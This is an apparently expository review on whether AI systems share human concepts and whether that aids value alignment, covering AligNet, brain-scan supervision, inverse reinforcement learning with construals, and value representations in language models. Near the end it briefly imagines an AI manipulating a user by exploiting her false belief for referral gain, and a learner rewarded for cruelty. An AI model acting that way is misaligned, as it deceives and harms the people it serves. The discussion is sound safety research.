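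On Sotala's view, the robot's concepts should depend on its job. It might group people and pallets together as things that block its route, and a second robot with identical cameras but a different job should categorize the things in the same warehouse differently. Yudkowsky's ranking implies that the robot's concepts would be most like ours for physical objects and least like ours for anything comparable to fatigue, effort or the self. If the resemblance in today's models comes mostly from human data, the robot's concepts should match ours less well in every area, even for boxes.

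*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* proposes to start testing these predictions in a simulated world whose basic elements are known. Researchers would train separate systems on different views of that world and check whether they recover those elements. To test Sotala's view, they would have to vary the rewards while keeping the sensors the same. They would also need people to learn the same simulated world, since otherwise they would again find out only whether the machines agree with one another. Today's language models are poor subjects for these tests because they start from human text, even if they later learn by trial and error.

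## Can a model be trained to organise concepts as people do?

Given pictures of a fox, a cat and a starfish, most people pick the starfish as the odd one out. Lampinen and Greff (2025) report in *Teaching AI to see the world more like we do* that most image models pick the cat, because they rely too much on superficial features such as texture and background colour. Researchers have tried to correct such differences by training models on human judgments, brain scans and sensory ratings, and by giving them a child's view of the world. The most thorough attempt so far is AligNet, which Lukas Muttenthaler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in *Nature* in 2025 as *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels*.

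Muttenthaler and colleagues trained image models directly on the 4.7 million THINGS judgments, which cover only 1,854 photographs. That is very few for a large network, so the models overfitted, meaning that they learned the peculiarities of those photographs, and almost all of them became worse at learning other categories. AligNet avoids this problem by training one model to imitate people's judgments and then using it to judge millions of new combinations of pictures.

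### How AligNet works

The model that imitates people is called the teacher. It starts as SigLIP-So400m, a network that learned from captioned pictures. The researchers freeze this network and fit a small adapter on top, which turns each picture's vector $x$ into a new one:

$$x' = Wx + b$$

They choose $W$ and $b$ so that the similarities between the new vectors predict people's odd-one-out choices. The target is the estimated probability of each choice, so if people are split over which of three pictures is the odd one out, the teacher's probabilities should be split too. A penalty keeps $W$ close to a simple change of scale, which protects the fine distinctions already captured in the network's vectors. The adapter raised the teacher's accuracy on THINGS from 44.2% to 61.7%, against a human ceiling of 66.7%.

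The teacher then sorts about 1.3 million photographs from ImageNet, a standard collection with 1,000 categories, into clusters. A program draws two photographs from one cluster and a third from another, and the teacher calculates how likely each pair is to be the closest. The researchers repeated this ten million times. Drawing the triplets completely at random gave consistently worse results.

Finally, other image models, the students, learn to copy the teacher's probabilities. Let $p$ be the teacher's probability that a given pair is the closest of the three, and $q$ the student's. Training minimises

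$$\frac{1}{B}\sum_{\text{triplets}}\;\sum_{\text{pairs}} p \log\frac{p}{q} \;+\; \lambda\,\lVert \theta - \theta^{*} \rVert^2$$

where $B$ is the number of triplets in a batch, $\theta$ contains the student's adjustable numbers and $\theta^{*}$ contains their values before this training. The first part is zero if the student's probabilities equal the teacher's and grows as they move apart. The second part discourages the student from changing more than it needs to.

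Suppose the teacher gives fox and cat a probability of 0.8 and the other two pairs 0.1 each. A student that picks the cat as the odd one out might give fox and starfish 0.5, fox and cat 0.3, and cat and starfish 0.2. The first part is then 0.55. If training moves the student to 0.7 for fox and cat and 0.15 for each of the other pairs, the first part falls to 0.03. Training has to change the student's vectors to do this, because the student's probabilities are calculated directly from them.

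### Beating the agreement between people

To test the students, Muttenthaler and colleagues collected Levels, a new dataset of odd-one-out judgments from 473 people. Some triplets came from three broadly different categories, some from one category, and some had two pictures from one category and one from another. This table gives the range of scores for seven students. In the "copying only" control, the students copied the original SigLIP network, without the adapter fitted to human judgments.

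| Triplets | Before | Copying only | AligNet | Agreement between people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Broad categories | 35–57% | 49–59% | 66–69% | 62% |
| Within one category | 41–63% | 55–60% | 59–63% | 66% |
| Two from one category | 70–94% | 88–93% | 93–94% | 89% |

On broad categories, the student models agreed with people more than people agreed with one another. This is possible because the models were scored against the majority answer. Suppose four out of five people pick the starfish and one picks the cat. A model that picks the starfish scores 100%. The researchers measured agreement between people by comparing each person's answer with the majority of the other four. The four who picked the starfish match and the one who picked the cat doesn't, so people score 80%.

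A model could therefore score above 62%, whereas 66.7% is a ceiling for THINGS because models there have to predict individual answers. The students still missed the majority answer on about a third of the broad triplets. Some of these misses are unavoidable, since another five people might have had a different majority. The researchers also asked Gemini 2.5 Pro, a multimodal language model, the same questions, and it got 61.3%.

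The students also improved on tests that differed more from their training. On one set of photographs that people had arranged on a screen by similarity, the students' rank correlation with people was between 0.04 and 0.49 before training and about 0.75 afterwards. The students also became more like people in which triplets they were unsure about. Before training, a student's uncertainty about a broad triplet was barely related to how long people took to answer it, with correlations of at most 0.18. Afterwards the correlation was about 0.5.

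### Does a more human-like model see better?

AligNet also made the models more useful for classifying images. In one-shot classification, a classifier built on the model's vectors gets one labelled picture of each category and has to classify new pictures. Accuracy improved in 32 of 40 combinations of model and dataset. In another test, a classifier that had learned "dog" from some breeds had to recognise other breeds as dogs, and all the models improved. On ImageNet-A, a collection of natural photographs that image models tend to misclassify, accuracy rose by up to 9.5 percentage points.

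In the copying-only control, students that copied the original SigLIP network got most of the same improvement in one-shot classification. The human judgments added a consistent but much smaller gain. This suggests that the students benefited mainly from learning from a strong teacher, and only a little from that teacher being more human-like. SigLIP models also became slightly worse at recognising drawings and corrupted pictures, and a newer version, SigLIP2, gained nothing or lost a little on several tests with unusual pictures.

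Another control shows that a network can learn roughly how people group things without learning to recognise many of them. The researchers trained a network from scratch on only the teacher's ten million answers. It did almost as well as the other students at the odd-one-out task on THINGS, but its one-shot accuracy on ImageNet was only about 27%, compared with 56% for a SigLIP model of the same size.

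Nobody tested whether AligNet makes a system safer. The student models turn pictures into vectors but don't follow instructions or choose actions, so the experiments couldn't show whether they would misapply a rule or cause harm. The training pictures, like those in THINGS, leave out concepts such as "consent". The photographs in ImageNet-A happen to be hard for models, but a capable system that searched for gaps in its training would be a much harder test.

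Muttenthaler and colleagues also note that their method ignores how context changes what people find similar, and that it may miss differences between individuals and cultures. They doubt that a perfect match with human judgments is always desirable, because those judgments have flaws too.

### Learning from brain scans

*Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* (Chen, Qi and colleagues, 2025) tests a method similar to the training on brain activity that Sotala proposed in 2015. The method compares relationships among the brain's representations of objects with those among the model's, whereas Sotala's would have checked particular groupings.

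The researchers used scans recorded while people looked at pictures. The scans came from functional MRI, which measures activity across the brain through changes in blood flow. Training alternates between looking for the best match between the objects in the model and those in the brain, and adjusting both sets of vectors so that their relationships become more alike. With CLIP, another network that learned from captioned pictures, the researchers trained on 150 kinds of object and kept back 50 others. The distance between model and brain shrank steadily for both groups. This is slightly weaker evidence that the image model became more like the brain than it first appears, because the part of the system that reads the scans also learns during training and may account for some of the change.

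The THINGS judgments are a better test, since Chen and colleagues didn't train on them. Training on brain scans raised accuracy from 43.7% to 49.9%, about a quarter of the way to the ceiling. AligNet raised a small SigLIP model from a similar starting point, 43.2%, to 62.5%, but its teacher model had learned from THINGS judgments, so the training was partly preparation for the test. The smaller gain from brain scans is in one way more impressive, because it carried over to a task the model had never been trained on.

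Chen and colleagues also found that making models larger helped with narrow categories but not with broad ones. When one family of models grew from 22 million to 304 million adjustable numbers, its one-shot accuracy rose from 74.9% to 85.9% on narrow categories such as socks and swans, but fell slightly, from 54.4% to 52.8%, on broad ones such as "clothing" and "bird". Brain supervision improved accuracy on broad categories. The gain was largest for telling living from non-living things, where it averaged about 20%, and a small CLIP model trained this way beat an ordinary CLIP model almost five times its size.

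They call these broad categories "abstract", but the categories still include things you can photograph, such as birds. They also argue that matching the brain caused the improvement, because the quality of a model's broad categories rose almost linearly with its match to the brain. But any two measures that improve steadily during training would show the same pattern. Their argument would be more convincing if models trained equally long on mismatched scans failed to improve.

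### Teaching models the reasons for people's choices

AligNet's student models learned which pictures people group together, but their training didn't include the reasons. In October 2026, *Aligning MLLMs with the Latent Structure of Human Cognition* described a way to teach multimodal language models those reasons, using the 66 dimensions that researchers had derived from the THINGS judgments.

For each triplet, the method removes one dimension at a time and checks how much the predicted choice changes:

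$$\Delta_d = \left| P(i,j) - P_{\text{without } d}(i,j) \right|$$

In the earlier example with two qualities, the tomato scored 2 for redness and 1 for suitability for throwing, the lipstick 2 and 0, and the rock 0 and 2. The formula gave tomato and lipstick an 87% chance of being the closest pair. Removing redness lowers this to 11%, and removing suitability for throwing raises it to 96%. Removing redness changes the probability much more, so the method treats redness as the reason for the choice.

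A language model then writes a short explanation based on that dimension. The researchers trained three sizes of Qwen3-VL on 80,000 such explanations, each followed by people's answer, along with about 229,000 ordinary examples to keep the models from forgetting their other skills. They tested them on about 454,000 new triplets:

| Model | Answering at once | Reasoning first | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
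| 4B | 41.5% | 53.4% | 56.8% |
| 8B | 40.5% | 52.3% | 57.0% |
| 30B | 37.1% | 55.4% | 56.2% |

The ceiling here is 68.7%. Most of the improvement over answering immediately came from letting the model reason first. For the largest model, the training added less than one further percentage point. The researchers think their method also limits performance, partly because it gives each choice a single reason when people often weigh several. The trained models did better on one general test of multimodal ability and worse on another, where the largest model's score fell by 3.6 points.

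When the researchers used the question to tell the 4B model which dimension mattered most, without training it, its accuracy fell from 53.4% to 49.0%. Evidently, a model can be told which dimension matters most and still not weigh it as people do.

Another AI model judged a sample of the training explanations and found that 93% used the right dimension, but only 70% were logically valid and 45% were forced in some way. It would be surprising if such poor explanations helped, and the models may have learned only from the correct answers that came with them. To address that possibility, the researchers compared their models with Centaur, a text-trained model fitted to the results of many psychology experiments, which scored 52.0%. But Centaur is a different model with different training, so this comparison can't settle whether the explanations helped. To settle that, the researchers would need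 to train the same Qwen models on the same triplets without explanations.

A model that copies people's reasons too faithfully may also copy their biases. The researchers note that gender stereotypes had appeared among dimensions derived from people's behaviour, and warn that more abstract dimensions could carry other social biases into a model.

### Training on sensory ratings

Language models could already rate some sensory qualities quite well, but small models often did badly. In March 2026, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, tried to fix this by training GPT-4o-mini on human ratings. One version learned from English ratings of 2,358 words on all 11 Lancaster scales. Another learned from Dutch ratings of the same concepts on the six sensory scales. The researchers tested both on 1,572 other words,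 using RSA to compare the models with people:

| Training | English words | Dutch words |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| English ratings | 0.72 | 0.64 |
| Dutch ratings | 0.58 | 0.72 |

Most of the improvement carried over from one language to the other, so the model hadn't just memorised facts about particular English or Dutch words. Training on the senses in Dutch also raised the score for movement in English from 0.11 to 0.35. Taste had the lowest correlation after training in English (0.56, up from 0.36), probably because people's taste ratings vary so little.

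The improvement depended much more on the kind of training question. A third version learned from 800 multiple-choice questions about how things look, sound, feel, taste and smell. It improved only a little at rating words, and on 5 of the 11 scales it was no better than the original model. Wu and colleagues conclude that the type of training task is critical. They may be right, but the comparison is uneven because the version trained on English ratings had almost 26,000 examples.

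They also argue that training reorganised the model's representations. Their evidence is that the trained model's most accurate ratings were for different words than the original's. But the "representations" in this study are the ratings themselves, since OpenAI doesn't let outsiders inspect GPT-4o-mini's internal state. The original model's ratings for vision had a correlation of −0.08 with people's. GPT-4o-mini can describe what an apple looks like, so it seems unlikely that it lacked information about which words involve sight. It may have misinterpreted what the scale measured, and the 26,000 training examples would have corrected that. This would explain why training transferred between languages and from the senses to movement, and why the most accurately rated words changed, without any change in the model's concepts.

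### Giving a network a child's experience

All these methods correct a model after it has learned from data very unlike a person's experience. A more ambitious approach is to train the model on data closer to that experience. Vong, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Grounded language acquisition through the eyes and ears of a single child*, trained a network on video from a head-mounted camera that one child wore between the ages of 6 and 25 months. The 61 hours of video contained 37,500 utterances and covered only about 1% of the child's waking hours.

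The network learned by association. Training moved the vector for an utterance closer to the vector for what the camera saw at that moment, and further from the vectors for what it saw at other moments. The researchers tested the network much as psychologists test infants, by giving it a word and four pictures to choose from. On 22 common concepts such as "ball" and "crib", with pictures from the same child's recordings, it chose correctly 61.6% of the time, where guessing gets 25%. When they shuffled the training data so that the words no longer matched the pictures, the score fell to 26.7%. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned pictures, scored 66.7%, only a little higher than the network trained on the child's recordings.

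The gap was much larger on pictures from other sources. On pictures of 64 kinds of object against a white background, the child-trained network scored 34.7% and CLIP scored 99.4%. The network had learned "stairs" as two separate groups of pictures, one indoors and one outdoors, and it did poorly on things whose appearance varies a lot, such as hands and toys.

Vong and Lake (2025), in *On the robustness of modeling grounded word learning*, repeated the experiment with about 500 hours of video from three children and automatically transcribed speech. Networks trained on each child's recordings learned to match words to objects, so the first result wasn't specific to one child. The choice of network made only a modest difference, but the results varied with which child's recordings the network learned from. A related model did very poorly on video from adults' head cameras. *BabyVLM-V2* (2025)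 attributes this to the training recordings, which came from three babies in four homes, while the adult video came from 923 people and contained many objects the model had never seen.

More video may not be enough. In *EgoBabyVLM*, Lin, Rust and colleagues (2026) used 863 hours from 31 children, and their networks scored close to chance. Their test was harder than Vong's, since it included rare words, adjectives and grammar. They attribute the low scores to the weak connection between what children hear and what they see. An adult may say "put your shoes on" while the child is looking at the cat. To measure this connection, they used an existing model to score how well each utterance fits its picture, and compared the scores with those for shuffled pairs. The result is 0 if the real pairs score just like the shuffled ones and 1 if the two sets of scores don't overlap. It was 0.012 for the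 children's video, 0.193 for instructional videos and 0.916 for pictures with carefully chosen captions.

When Lin and colleagues trained the same kinds of network on a similar amount of captioned pictures, the results approached CLIP's, so the amount of data was not the main problem. Children learn from weakly matched data, so they must be using something that these networks lack. They can follow an adult's gaze, reach for things and ask what they are. They may also start with an idea of what an object is, as Spelke's work on core knowledge suggests. *Objects Before Words* (Silva, Gebreselasie and colleagues, 2026) builds a version of this idea into a network. The system first picks out possible objects in the video and tracks them for a short time around each utterance. It then matches the words to these objects, so it can use an object that appears slightly before or after its name is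 spoken.

None of these experiments checked whether the networks group objects as people do. A network can learn which picture goes with "cat" and still represent a cat as more like a cushion than a fish. Training on data that resemble human experience doesn't guarantee human-like groups either. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested four older network designs, each trained either on ImageNet or on Ecoset, a collection of pictures designed to reflect human experience better. In the 12 comparisons on Levels, the Ecoset version agreed with people more than the ImageNet version did in six and less in six.

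### New concepts or better answers?

We have only GPT-4o-mini's answers, so we can't tell whether it organises concepts as people do or has only learned which answers to give. AligNet's student models make their choices directly from their internal vectors, so better choices mean that the vectors have changed. Before training, for instance, one model represented lizards as similar to some plants and fruits with the same colours and textures. Afterwards, it represented them as similar to other animals. These changes appeared throughout the network but were larger in the later layers.

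The vectors could still have changed for the wrong reasons, as they did in the networks that relied on a single added pixel. Muttenthaler and colleagues tested this by comparing an AligNet student with its copying-only counterpart. They found 200 pairs of pictures, each pair from one category, whose similarity differed most between the two networks. They asked 49 people to rate how similar the pictures in each pair were in what they showed, ignoring superficial features. The ratings correlated at 0.64 with the AligNet student's similarities and at −0.12 with those of the copying-only student, which seemed to separate pictures by things like colour and style. This is good evidence that the AligNet student's vectors changed for the right reasons, because the training included no human judgments of these pictures and a network that had only learned to separate broad categories would have had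 no advantage.

Even if training really changes a model, the model may not have learned a new concept. The researchers also fitted adapters directly to some of the students, without changing the networks themselves. For the small SigLIP model, the adapter alone raised accuracy on broad categories from 46.9% to 68.2%, almost the same as full AligNet training. Its vectors already contained the distinctions that people make, but with the wrong weights. For the largest network trained on ImageNet labels, the adapter raised accuracy from 35.5% to only 41.8%, while AligNet raised it to 68.6%. With AligNet training, that network seems to have learned something it didn't have before, or at least didn't have in a form that a simple adapter could use.

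There is some evidence that the Qwen models changed internally. The researchers recorded the 4B model's internal state just after it had seen a picture, before it had written anything, and compared it with brain scans from four people. The match improved for all four. The model wasn't doing the odd-one-out task at that point, so the change can't be only a better way of answering it. But the researchers considered the negative changes tiny and set them all to almost zero, so the published brain maps don't show where the match got worse.

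The Qwen models were tested on new triplets, but these combined the same 1,854 objects used in training, so a model could do well by learning where each object belongs. Chen and colleagues' 50 unseen categories are a better check. A still stricter test would leave a whole kind of object, such as animals, out of the training, then see whether the model groups a lizard with a dog or with a leaf of the same colour.

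Researchers should also test the model on a task it wasn't trained on. If training on sensory ratings changed the model's concepts, the model should mention more feelings and sensations when asked what comes to mind for "sympathy". In an open model, researchers could then undo the change inside the network and check whether the ratings and the free answers both return to what they were before training. If only the ratings did, the training would have taught the model to give different ratings without changing its concepts.

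## Does sharing human concepts make an AI safer?

The example of the child and the juice makes it plausible that an AI needs human concepts before it can pursue human values, but it doesn't show how much harm a mismatch could do. *Concept Alignment as a Prerequisite for Value Alignment* (Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues, 2023) puts the argument into mathematical form, using an AI that has to work out what somebody wants from what they do.

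### Alice and the bakery

Inverse reinforcement learning is reinforcement learning run backwards: the system observes behaviour and looks for a reward that would explain it. If $\zeta$ is the path that somebody takes and $R$ is a possible set of rewards, Bayes' rule gives

$$P(R \mid \zeta) = \frac{P(\zeta \mid R)\,P(R)}{P(\zeta)}$$

Someone who walks past three restaurants to reach a fourth probably prefers the fourth, because the walk would make little sense otherwise. But to calculate $P(\zeta \mid R)$, the observer has to assume something about how people plan, usually that they have a complete and correct picture of their surroundings and choose the best or nearly the best path.

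People plan with a construal, a simplified picture that leaves out details they haven't noticed or don't want to think about. In Rane and colleagues' example, Alice wants coffee and would much rather go to a small bakery than to a fast-food restaurant, where she has to queue and pay too much. The bakery is in a courtyard that can only be reached through a building that happens to be unlocked. Alice doesn't know this, so she goes to the fast-food restaurant. An observer who knows about the building and assumes that Alice does too will conclude that she prefers fast food.

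The proposed solution is to infer the rewards and the construal together:

$$P(R, \tilde{T} \mid \zeta) \;\propto\; P(R, \tilde{T})\; P(\zeta \mid R, \tilde{T})$$

The sign $\propto$ means "is proportional to". $\tilde{T}$ is what Alice expects each action to lead to, while $T$ is what it really leads to. Suppose the observer starts out thinking Alice is equally likely to prefer either place, and equally likely to know or not know about the building. That makes four equally likely combinations. Her trip to the fast-food restaurant rules out only the one in which she prefers the bakery and knows how to reach it. She prefers the bakery in one of the remaining three, so the observer should give this a probability of 1/3. An observer who assumes that she knows about the building would give it zero. If she goes to the bakery on another day, when the courtyard gate is open, the only combination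 that fits both trips is that she prefers the bakery and doesn't know about the building.

### How much could a mismatch cost?

To put a limit on the damage, Rane and colleagues use a result that Viano, Huang and colleagues (2020) proved in *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch*. Let $V_{\text{con}}$ be the total reward that an AI earns if it takes Alice's construal into account, and $V_{\text{IRL}}$ the total if it assumes that she plans with the true picture. Then

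$$\left|V_{\text{con}} - V_{\text{IRL}}\right| \le \frac{\gamma\,R_{\max}}{(1-\gamma)^2}\;\max_{s,a}\sum_{s'}\left|T(s' \mid s,a) - \tilde{T}(s' \mid s,a)\right|$$

$R_{\max}$ is the size of the largest reward or penalty in a single step, and $\gamma$ again makes later rewards count for less. The last part is the mismatch. For each action in each situation, it adds up the differences between the real probabilities of the possible results and the probabilities Alice expects, then takes the largest of these sums.

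Suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9, $R_{\max}$ is 1 and the mismatch is 0.1, so Alice puts at most 5% of the probability on the wrong result. The bound is then 0.9 × 1 / 0.01 × 0.1 = 9. An AI that received the largest reward at every step would reach a total of only 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Under this bound, a small mistake about Alice's expectations could therefore reduce the total reward by almost that much.

However, a worst-case bound only rules out losses above 9. The loss may never come close to 9, and there may be no loss at all. In the example Viano and colleagues use to argue that their bound is tight, the loss is $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times the mismatch, which is 0.9 with the numbers above, a tenth of the bound.

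The bound is also no help in Alice's own case. She expects to find the building locked when it is certain to be open, so the mismatch is 2, the largest possible value, and the bound is 180. Two totals that both lie between −10 and 10 can't differ by more than 20 anyway. The exact figure also may not apply to her, because Viano and colleagues proved the bound for demonstrators whose actions have different results, such as someone driving a different car. Alice's actions have the same results as anyone else's, and she is only mistaken about what those results will be.

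Rane and colleagues call concept alignment a "prerequisite", which means that value alignment fails without it. An upper bound can't establish this, because it can only show that the loss is small when the mismatch is small enough.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, come closer to showing that a mismatch does damage. They measure the distance between two sets of rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means both rank every possible way of behaving in the same order and 0.5 means they are nearly unrelated. They prove that no standard method can guarantee a distance below 0.5 if an observer is even slightly wrong about either the results a person plans for or how much the person discounts the future. But an observer using one of the common methods can be completely wrong about how carefully the person chooses and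 still infer the right ranking.

This is again a worst case. Some rewards would badly mislead the observer, but people may not have rewards like these, and Skalse and Abate suggest that ruling them out in advance might avoid the problem. Their result is compatible with the modest loss in Viano and colleagues' example, because an AI can copy a person quite well and still be wrong about what the person wants. The mistake would matter most when the AI had to act in a situation where it had nobody to copy.

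### Can people do it?

Rane and colleagues also tested their method in simulated mazes. Each maze contained a pink goal, a yellow goal and several dark blue blocks. Some blocks had a light blue notch that a person could walk through, like the unlocked building. The researchers simulated four people and sent each through three mazes. The people differed in which goal they preferred and whether they understood the notches.

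The hard case was the person who preferred pink but didn't understand the notches. This person could reach the pink goal in only one maze and went to the yellow goal in the other two. An AI that inferred only rewards confidently concluded that the person preferred yellow. An AI that inferred rewards and construals together identified the preference for pink. When the person understood the notches, the two AIs did about equally well.

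The researchers then showed replays of the same paths to 100 people and asked which goal each person preferred:

| Simulated person | Participants who were right |
|---|---|
| Understands notches, prefers pink | 99% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers pink | 70% |
| Understands notches, prefers yellow | 98% |
| Doesn't understand notches, prefers yellow | 98% |

In the hard case, 70% of participants answered correctly, which is clearly better than guessing, but the other 30% made the same mistake as the simpler AI. The participants' answers correlated at 0.97 with those of the AI that considered construals and at 0.76 with those of the AI that didn't. Each correlation comes from only four points, so the difference between them is weak evidence. The instructions had warned participants that some people don't notice the notches, so the experiment shows that most people can take somebody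 else's construal into account once they know it may differ, but not that they would do so unprompted.

The AI also had to consider only two construals, which made its task easier. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an AI can't work out both what a person wants and how the person plans from one set of observations just by preferring simple explanations. Without some limit on the possible construals, an AI could explain any behaviour by assuming a strange enough construal. Rane and colleagues accept that their short, hand-written list of construals would not be enough outside the maze.

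A more basic problem is that Alice already understands doors and locks and is only mistaken about whether one building is locked. More importantly, an observer that shared her view of the building would make the same mistake and could never show her the way to the bakery. The most helpful observer knows that the building is unlocked and that Alice thinks it's locked. So the example supports requiring an AI to understand people's concepts, which is different from requiring it to organise its own concepts in the same way.

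### Learning values from a few examples

*Learning Human-like Representations to Enable Learning Human Values* (Wynn, Sucholutsky and Griffiths, 2023) provides more direct evidence about similarity. The researchers wrote 50 short descriptions of actions, such as stealing a quarter from a shopkeeper or refusing to pay for a taxi ride. People rated each action from 0 to 100 on ten qualities, including morality, honesty and fairness. Other people rated how similar the two actions were in each of the 1,225 possible pairs.

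A simple learning program then had to discover which actions people approved of. At each of 1,000 steps it chose one of ten actions and received a score close to the average human rating. It could not change its idea of which actions were similar, since the researchers gave it a fixed table of similarities from a language model. It used this table to guess the scores of actions it hadn't tried:

$$\hat{y} = K_*^{\top} K^{-1} y$$

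Here $y$ contains the scores the AI has received, $K$ the similarities among the actions it has tried, and $K_*$ their similarities to the new ones. Suppose it has tried only stealing a quarter, which scored 40 points below neutral. If its table gives stealing a quarter and not paying the taxi driver a similarity of 0.8, it predicts that not paying will score 32 points below neutral and will probably avoid it. If the similarity is 0.1, it predicts a score only 4 points below neutral and may well try it.

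The researchers ran this with tables from 20 language models, then tested the programs on 25 actions the programs had not tried. Programs with more human-like tables chose more moral actions, with a correlation of 0.63. The correlation was 0.41 for honesty and 0.35 for fairness. The table's match with people's judgments of the similarity between old and new actions mattered most. For morality, the correlation with this match was 0.77, compared with 0.50 for the match among the old actions alone.

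The evidence that human-like tables make learning itself safer is less consistent. For four of the ten qualities, including morality and compassion, programs with more human-like tables took slightly more bad actions while learning. Wynn and colleagues explain that these extra actions scored just under the cutoff of 50, and that the programs took far fewer very bad actions. This is a reasonable defence, but it makes the result depend on how we count harm.

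Of the language models, GPT-4 had the most human-like table, but its correlation with the human table was only 0.40. When the researchers gradually blended each model's table with the human one, the programs improved, whichever model's table they used. This is better evidence that similarity itself helps than a comparison between models, which differ in many other ways. In a separate simulation, a program with a poor enough table did worse than one with no table, because it generalized incorrectly from what it had tried.

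When nine chatbots did the task directly, similarity made much less difference. It had a correlation of 0.10 with the average score and −0.16 with the number of immoral choices. The chatbots had little room to improve, since most of them made fewer than one immoral choice on average. They had presumably learned from their earlier training that stealing is wrong, so the task didn't test how they would learn a value new to them.

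### The U-shaped curve

More similarity isn't always better. Sucholutsky and Griffiths (2023), in *Alignment with human representations supports robust few-shot learning*, imagine a teacher who describes an unfamiliar object to a student by answering questions such as "Is it more like a cat or a chair?" If the student sees similarity differently, some of the answers will mislead. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of answers that would be the other way round for the student. The useful information in each answer, in bits, is

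$$C = 1 + \epsilon \log_2 \epsilon + (1-\epsilon)\log_2(1-\epsilon)$$

and the number of answers the student needs grows in proportion to $1/C$. If they disagree on 10% of answers, the student needs about 1.9 times as many as with perfect agreement. At 30% it is about 8.4 times, and at 50% the answers are useless. But at 90% it is 1.9 times again, since a student who knows that nearly every answer is the wrong way round can reverse them all. A graph of learning against similarity should therefore be U-shaped, with the worst results in the middle.

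To test this, Sucholutsky and Griffiths compared 491 image models with more than 425,000 similarity judgments from 1,200 people. Models with high or low similarity to people learned new categories from a few examples better than those in between. The pattern was the same for accuracy on three sets of difficult pictures:

| Pictures | Five most human-like models | Five nearest the average | Five least human-like |
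|---|---|---|---|
| Natural photographs that fool most models | 59.9% | 10.3% | 30.9% |
| Paintings, toys and statues | 61.6% | 39.2% | 51.3% |
| Black-and-white sketches | 48.1% | 26.9% | 38.1% |

These groups also differ in general ability. After the researchers adjusted for accuracy on ordinary photographs, the correlations between accuracy on the difficult pictures and distance from average similarity were only 0.11 to 0.24. In the few-shot tests, similarity accounted for about 20% of the differences between models given one example per category. Similarity mattered less for pictures of clothing, and less still for handwritten digits, which look nothing like the photographs used to measure it.

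The evidence is stronger for the right side of the U, where models are most similar to people, than for the left. In theory, the least human-like models do well because their judgments are the reverse of people's, but those in the study may have had other strengths. For example, every model in the BEiT family had very low similarity and learned well from few examples. Sucholutsky and Griffiths conclude that similarity to people is often enough for these benefits but isn't necessary. They also warn that increasing a model's similarity could make it worse if it moves into the middle of the range. That would be a problem for a rule that rewarded every small increase, though comparing different models can't show what happens to one model as it changes. In the AligNet experiments, which did change individual models, most of the improvement in learning came from copying a strong teacher.

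### Values inside language models

Recent studies of language models look at values more directly. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026; not the Liu who led the study of analogies) took 66 values from the AI company Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models. They trained copies of four open models on one value at a time, then checked how the training affected the other values in situations where two values conflicted. For example, if a model acted honestly in 60% of these cases before training on kindness and in 80% afterward, kindness would score 0.5 for honesty because the training had closed half of the gap to 100%.

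The researchers wanted to predict these side effects before training. They first compared the wording of the values' descriptions, which predicted almost nothing (a correlation of 0.05). Comparing the model's internal states when it acted for and against each value worked better, with the best method reaching 0.45 against a ceiling of 0.89. So how similar two values sound is a poor guide to whether training one will affect the other.

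Liu and colleagues also trained a model on 64 sets of six values. They then inserted a message into the conversation that made it look as if the model had already acted against its values, and checked whether it went back to them. Models were more likely to go back to their values if those values were close together inside the model, with a correlation of 0.43. This is some of the best evidence that the arrangement of values inside a model affects its safety. But the study didn't compare that arrangement with how people arrange values, so a set of values could be close together in a way that no person would recognise and still be robust.

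Two other studies offer similar evidence. *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?* (2025) reports that pushing a language model towards one value, through its instructions or a sparse autoencoder, changes other values too. In *BACH-V* (2026), researchers trained detectors on abstract descriptions of values and found that the internal patterns they detected could also steer the model's concrete decisions. A model's concept of fairness, for instance, may therefore affect what it decides as well as how it defines the word. It may still apply the concept to different cases than people do.

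### What could an AI do with human concepts?

An AI can understand a value without caring about it. Wynn and colleagues' control experiment is a small example. They rewarded the learning program for choosing actions with long descriptions, which has nothing to do with ethics, and compared the human similarity table with one that measured only length:

| Similarity table | Rewarded for | Average score while learning | Average score on new actions |
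|---|---|---|---|
| Human | Morality | 80.0 | 71.3 |
| Length | Morality | 44.1 | 51.6 |
| Human | Length | 70.2 | 48.3 |
| Length | Length | 80.4 | 44.3 |

The program with the human table learned fairly well to prefer long descriptions among the actions it could try, but this didn't help it much with new actions. A worse case is possible because reversing every score in $y$ also reverses every prediction in $\hat{y}$. A program with the human table that was rewarded for cruelty would be as good at finding new cruel actions as the original was at finding kind ones.

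This objection rules out treating human-like concepts as proof of safety, but they could still be one requirement among others. Wynn and colleagues themselves call similarity helpful but "not sufficient". When people try to teach an AI good values, it helps if the AI draws the right lessons from their examples, but we still need separate evidence that the teaching worked.

A better understanding of people could also help an AI deceive them. An AI that knows Alice wrongly thinks a building is locked can tell her it's open, or it can keep quiet and send her to a fast-food restaurant that pays for referrals. Both actions depend on the same correct inference about her belief, so removing the AI's ability to manipulate her would also remove some of its ability to help her.

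Making an AI's concepts less human-like would be a poor defence against deception. To deceive someone, an AI has to predict what they believe, and it could learn to do this with concepts very different from theirs. Human-like concepts might even make deception easier to catch, if they make the AI's internal states easier for people to interpret, but the difficulty of finding human concepts in current networks is a reason for caution. A safety test would have to look at what the AI does when it knows something the user doesn't and gains from the user's ignorance.

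### Whose concepts should count?

"Human concepts" are usually averages across people. Sucholutsky and Griffiths point out that the average of many people's similarity judgments may not match any one person's. The same problem appeared in the odd-one-out data, where people disagreed with one another much more than with their own earlier answers. Wynn and colleagues' ratings came from English-speaking internet users in the United States, whose views on what is fair or loyal can't represent everyone's.

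One of their ten qualities was how difficult people found an action. When the program had to learn this quality, a more human-like table didn't help it with new actions, and the correlation was negative (−0.24). The researchers suspect that this is because difficulty depends on the person. Tutoring a student is easy for some people and hard for others, so there may be no common standard to learn.

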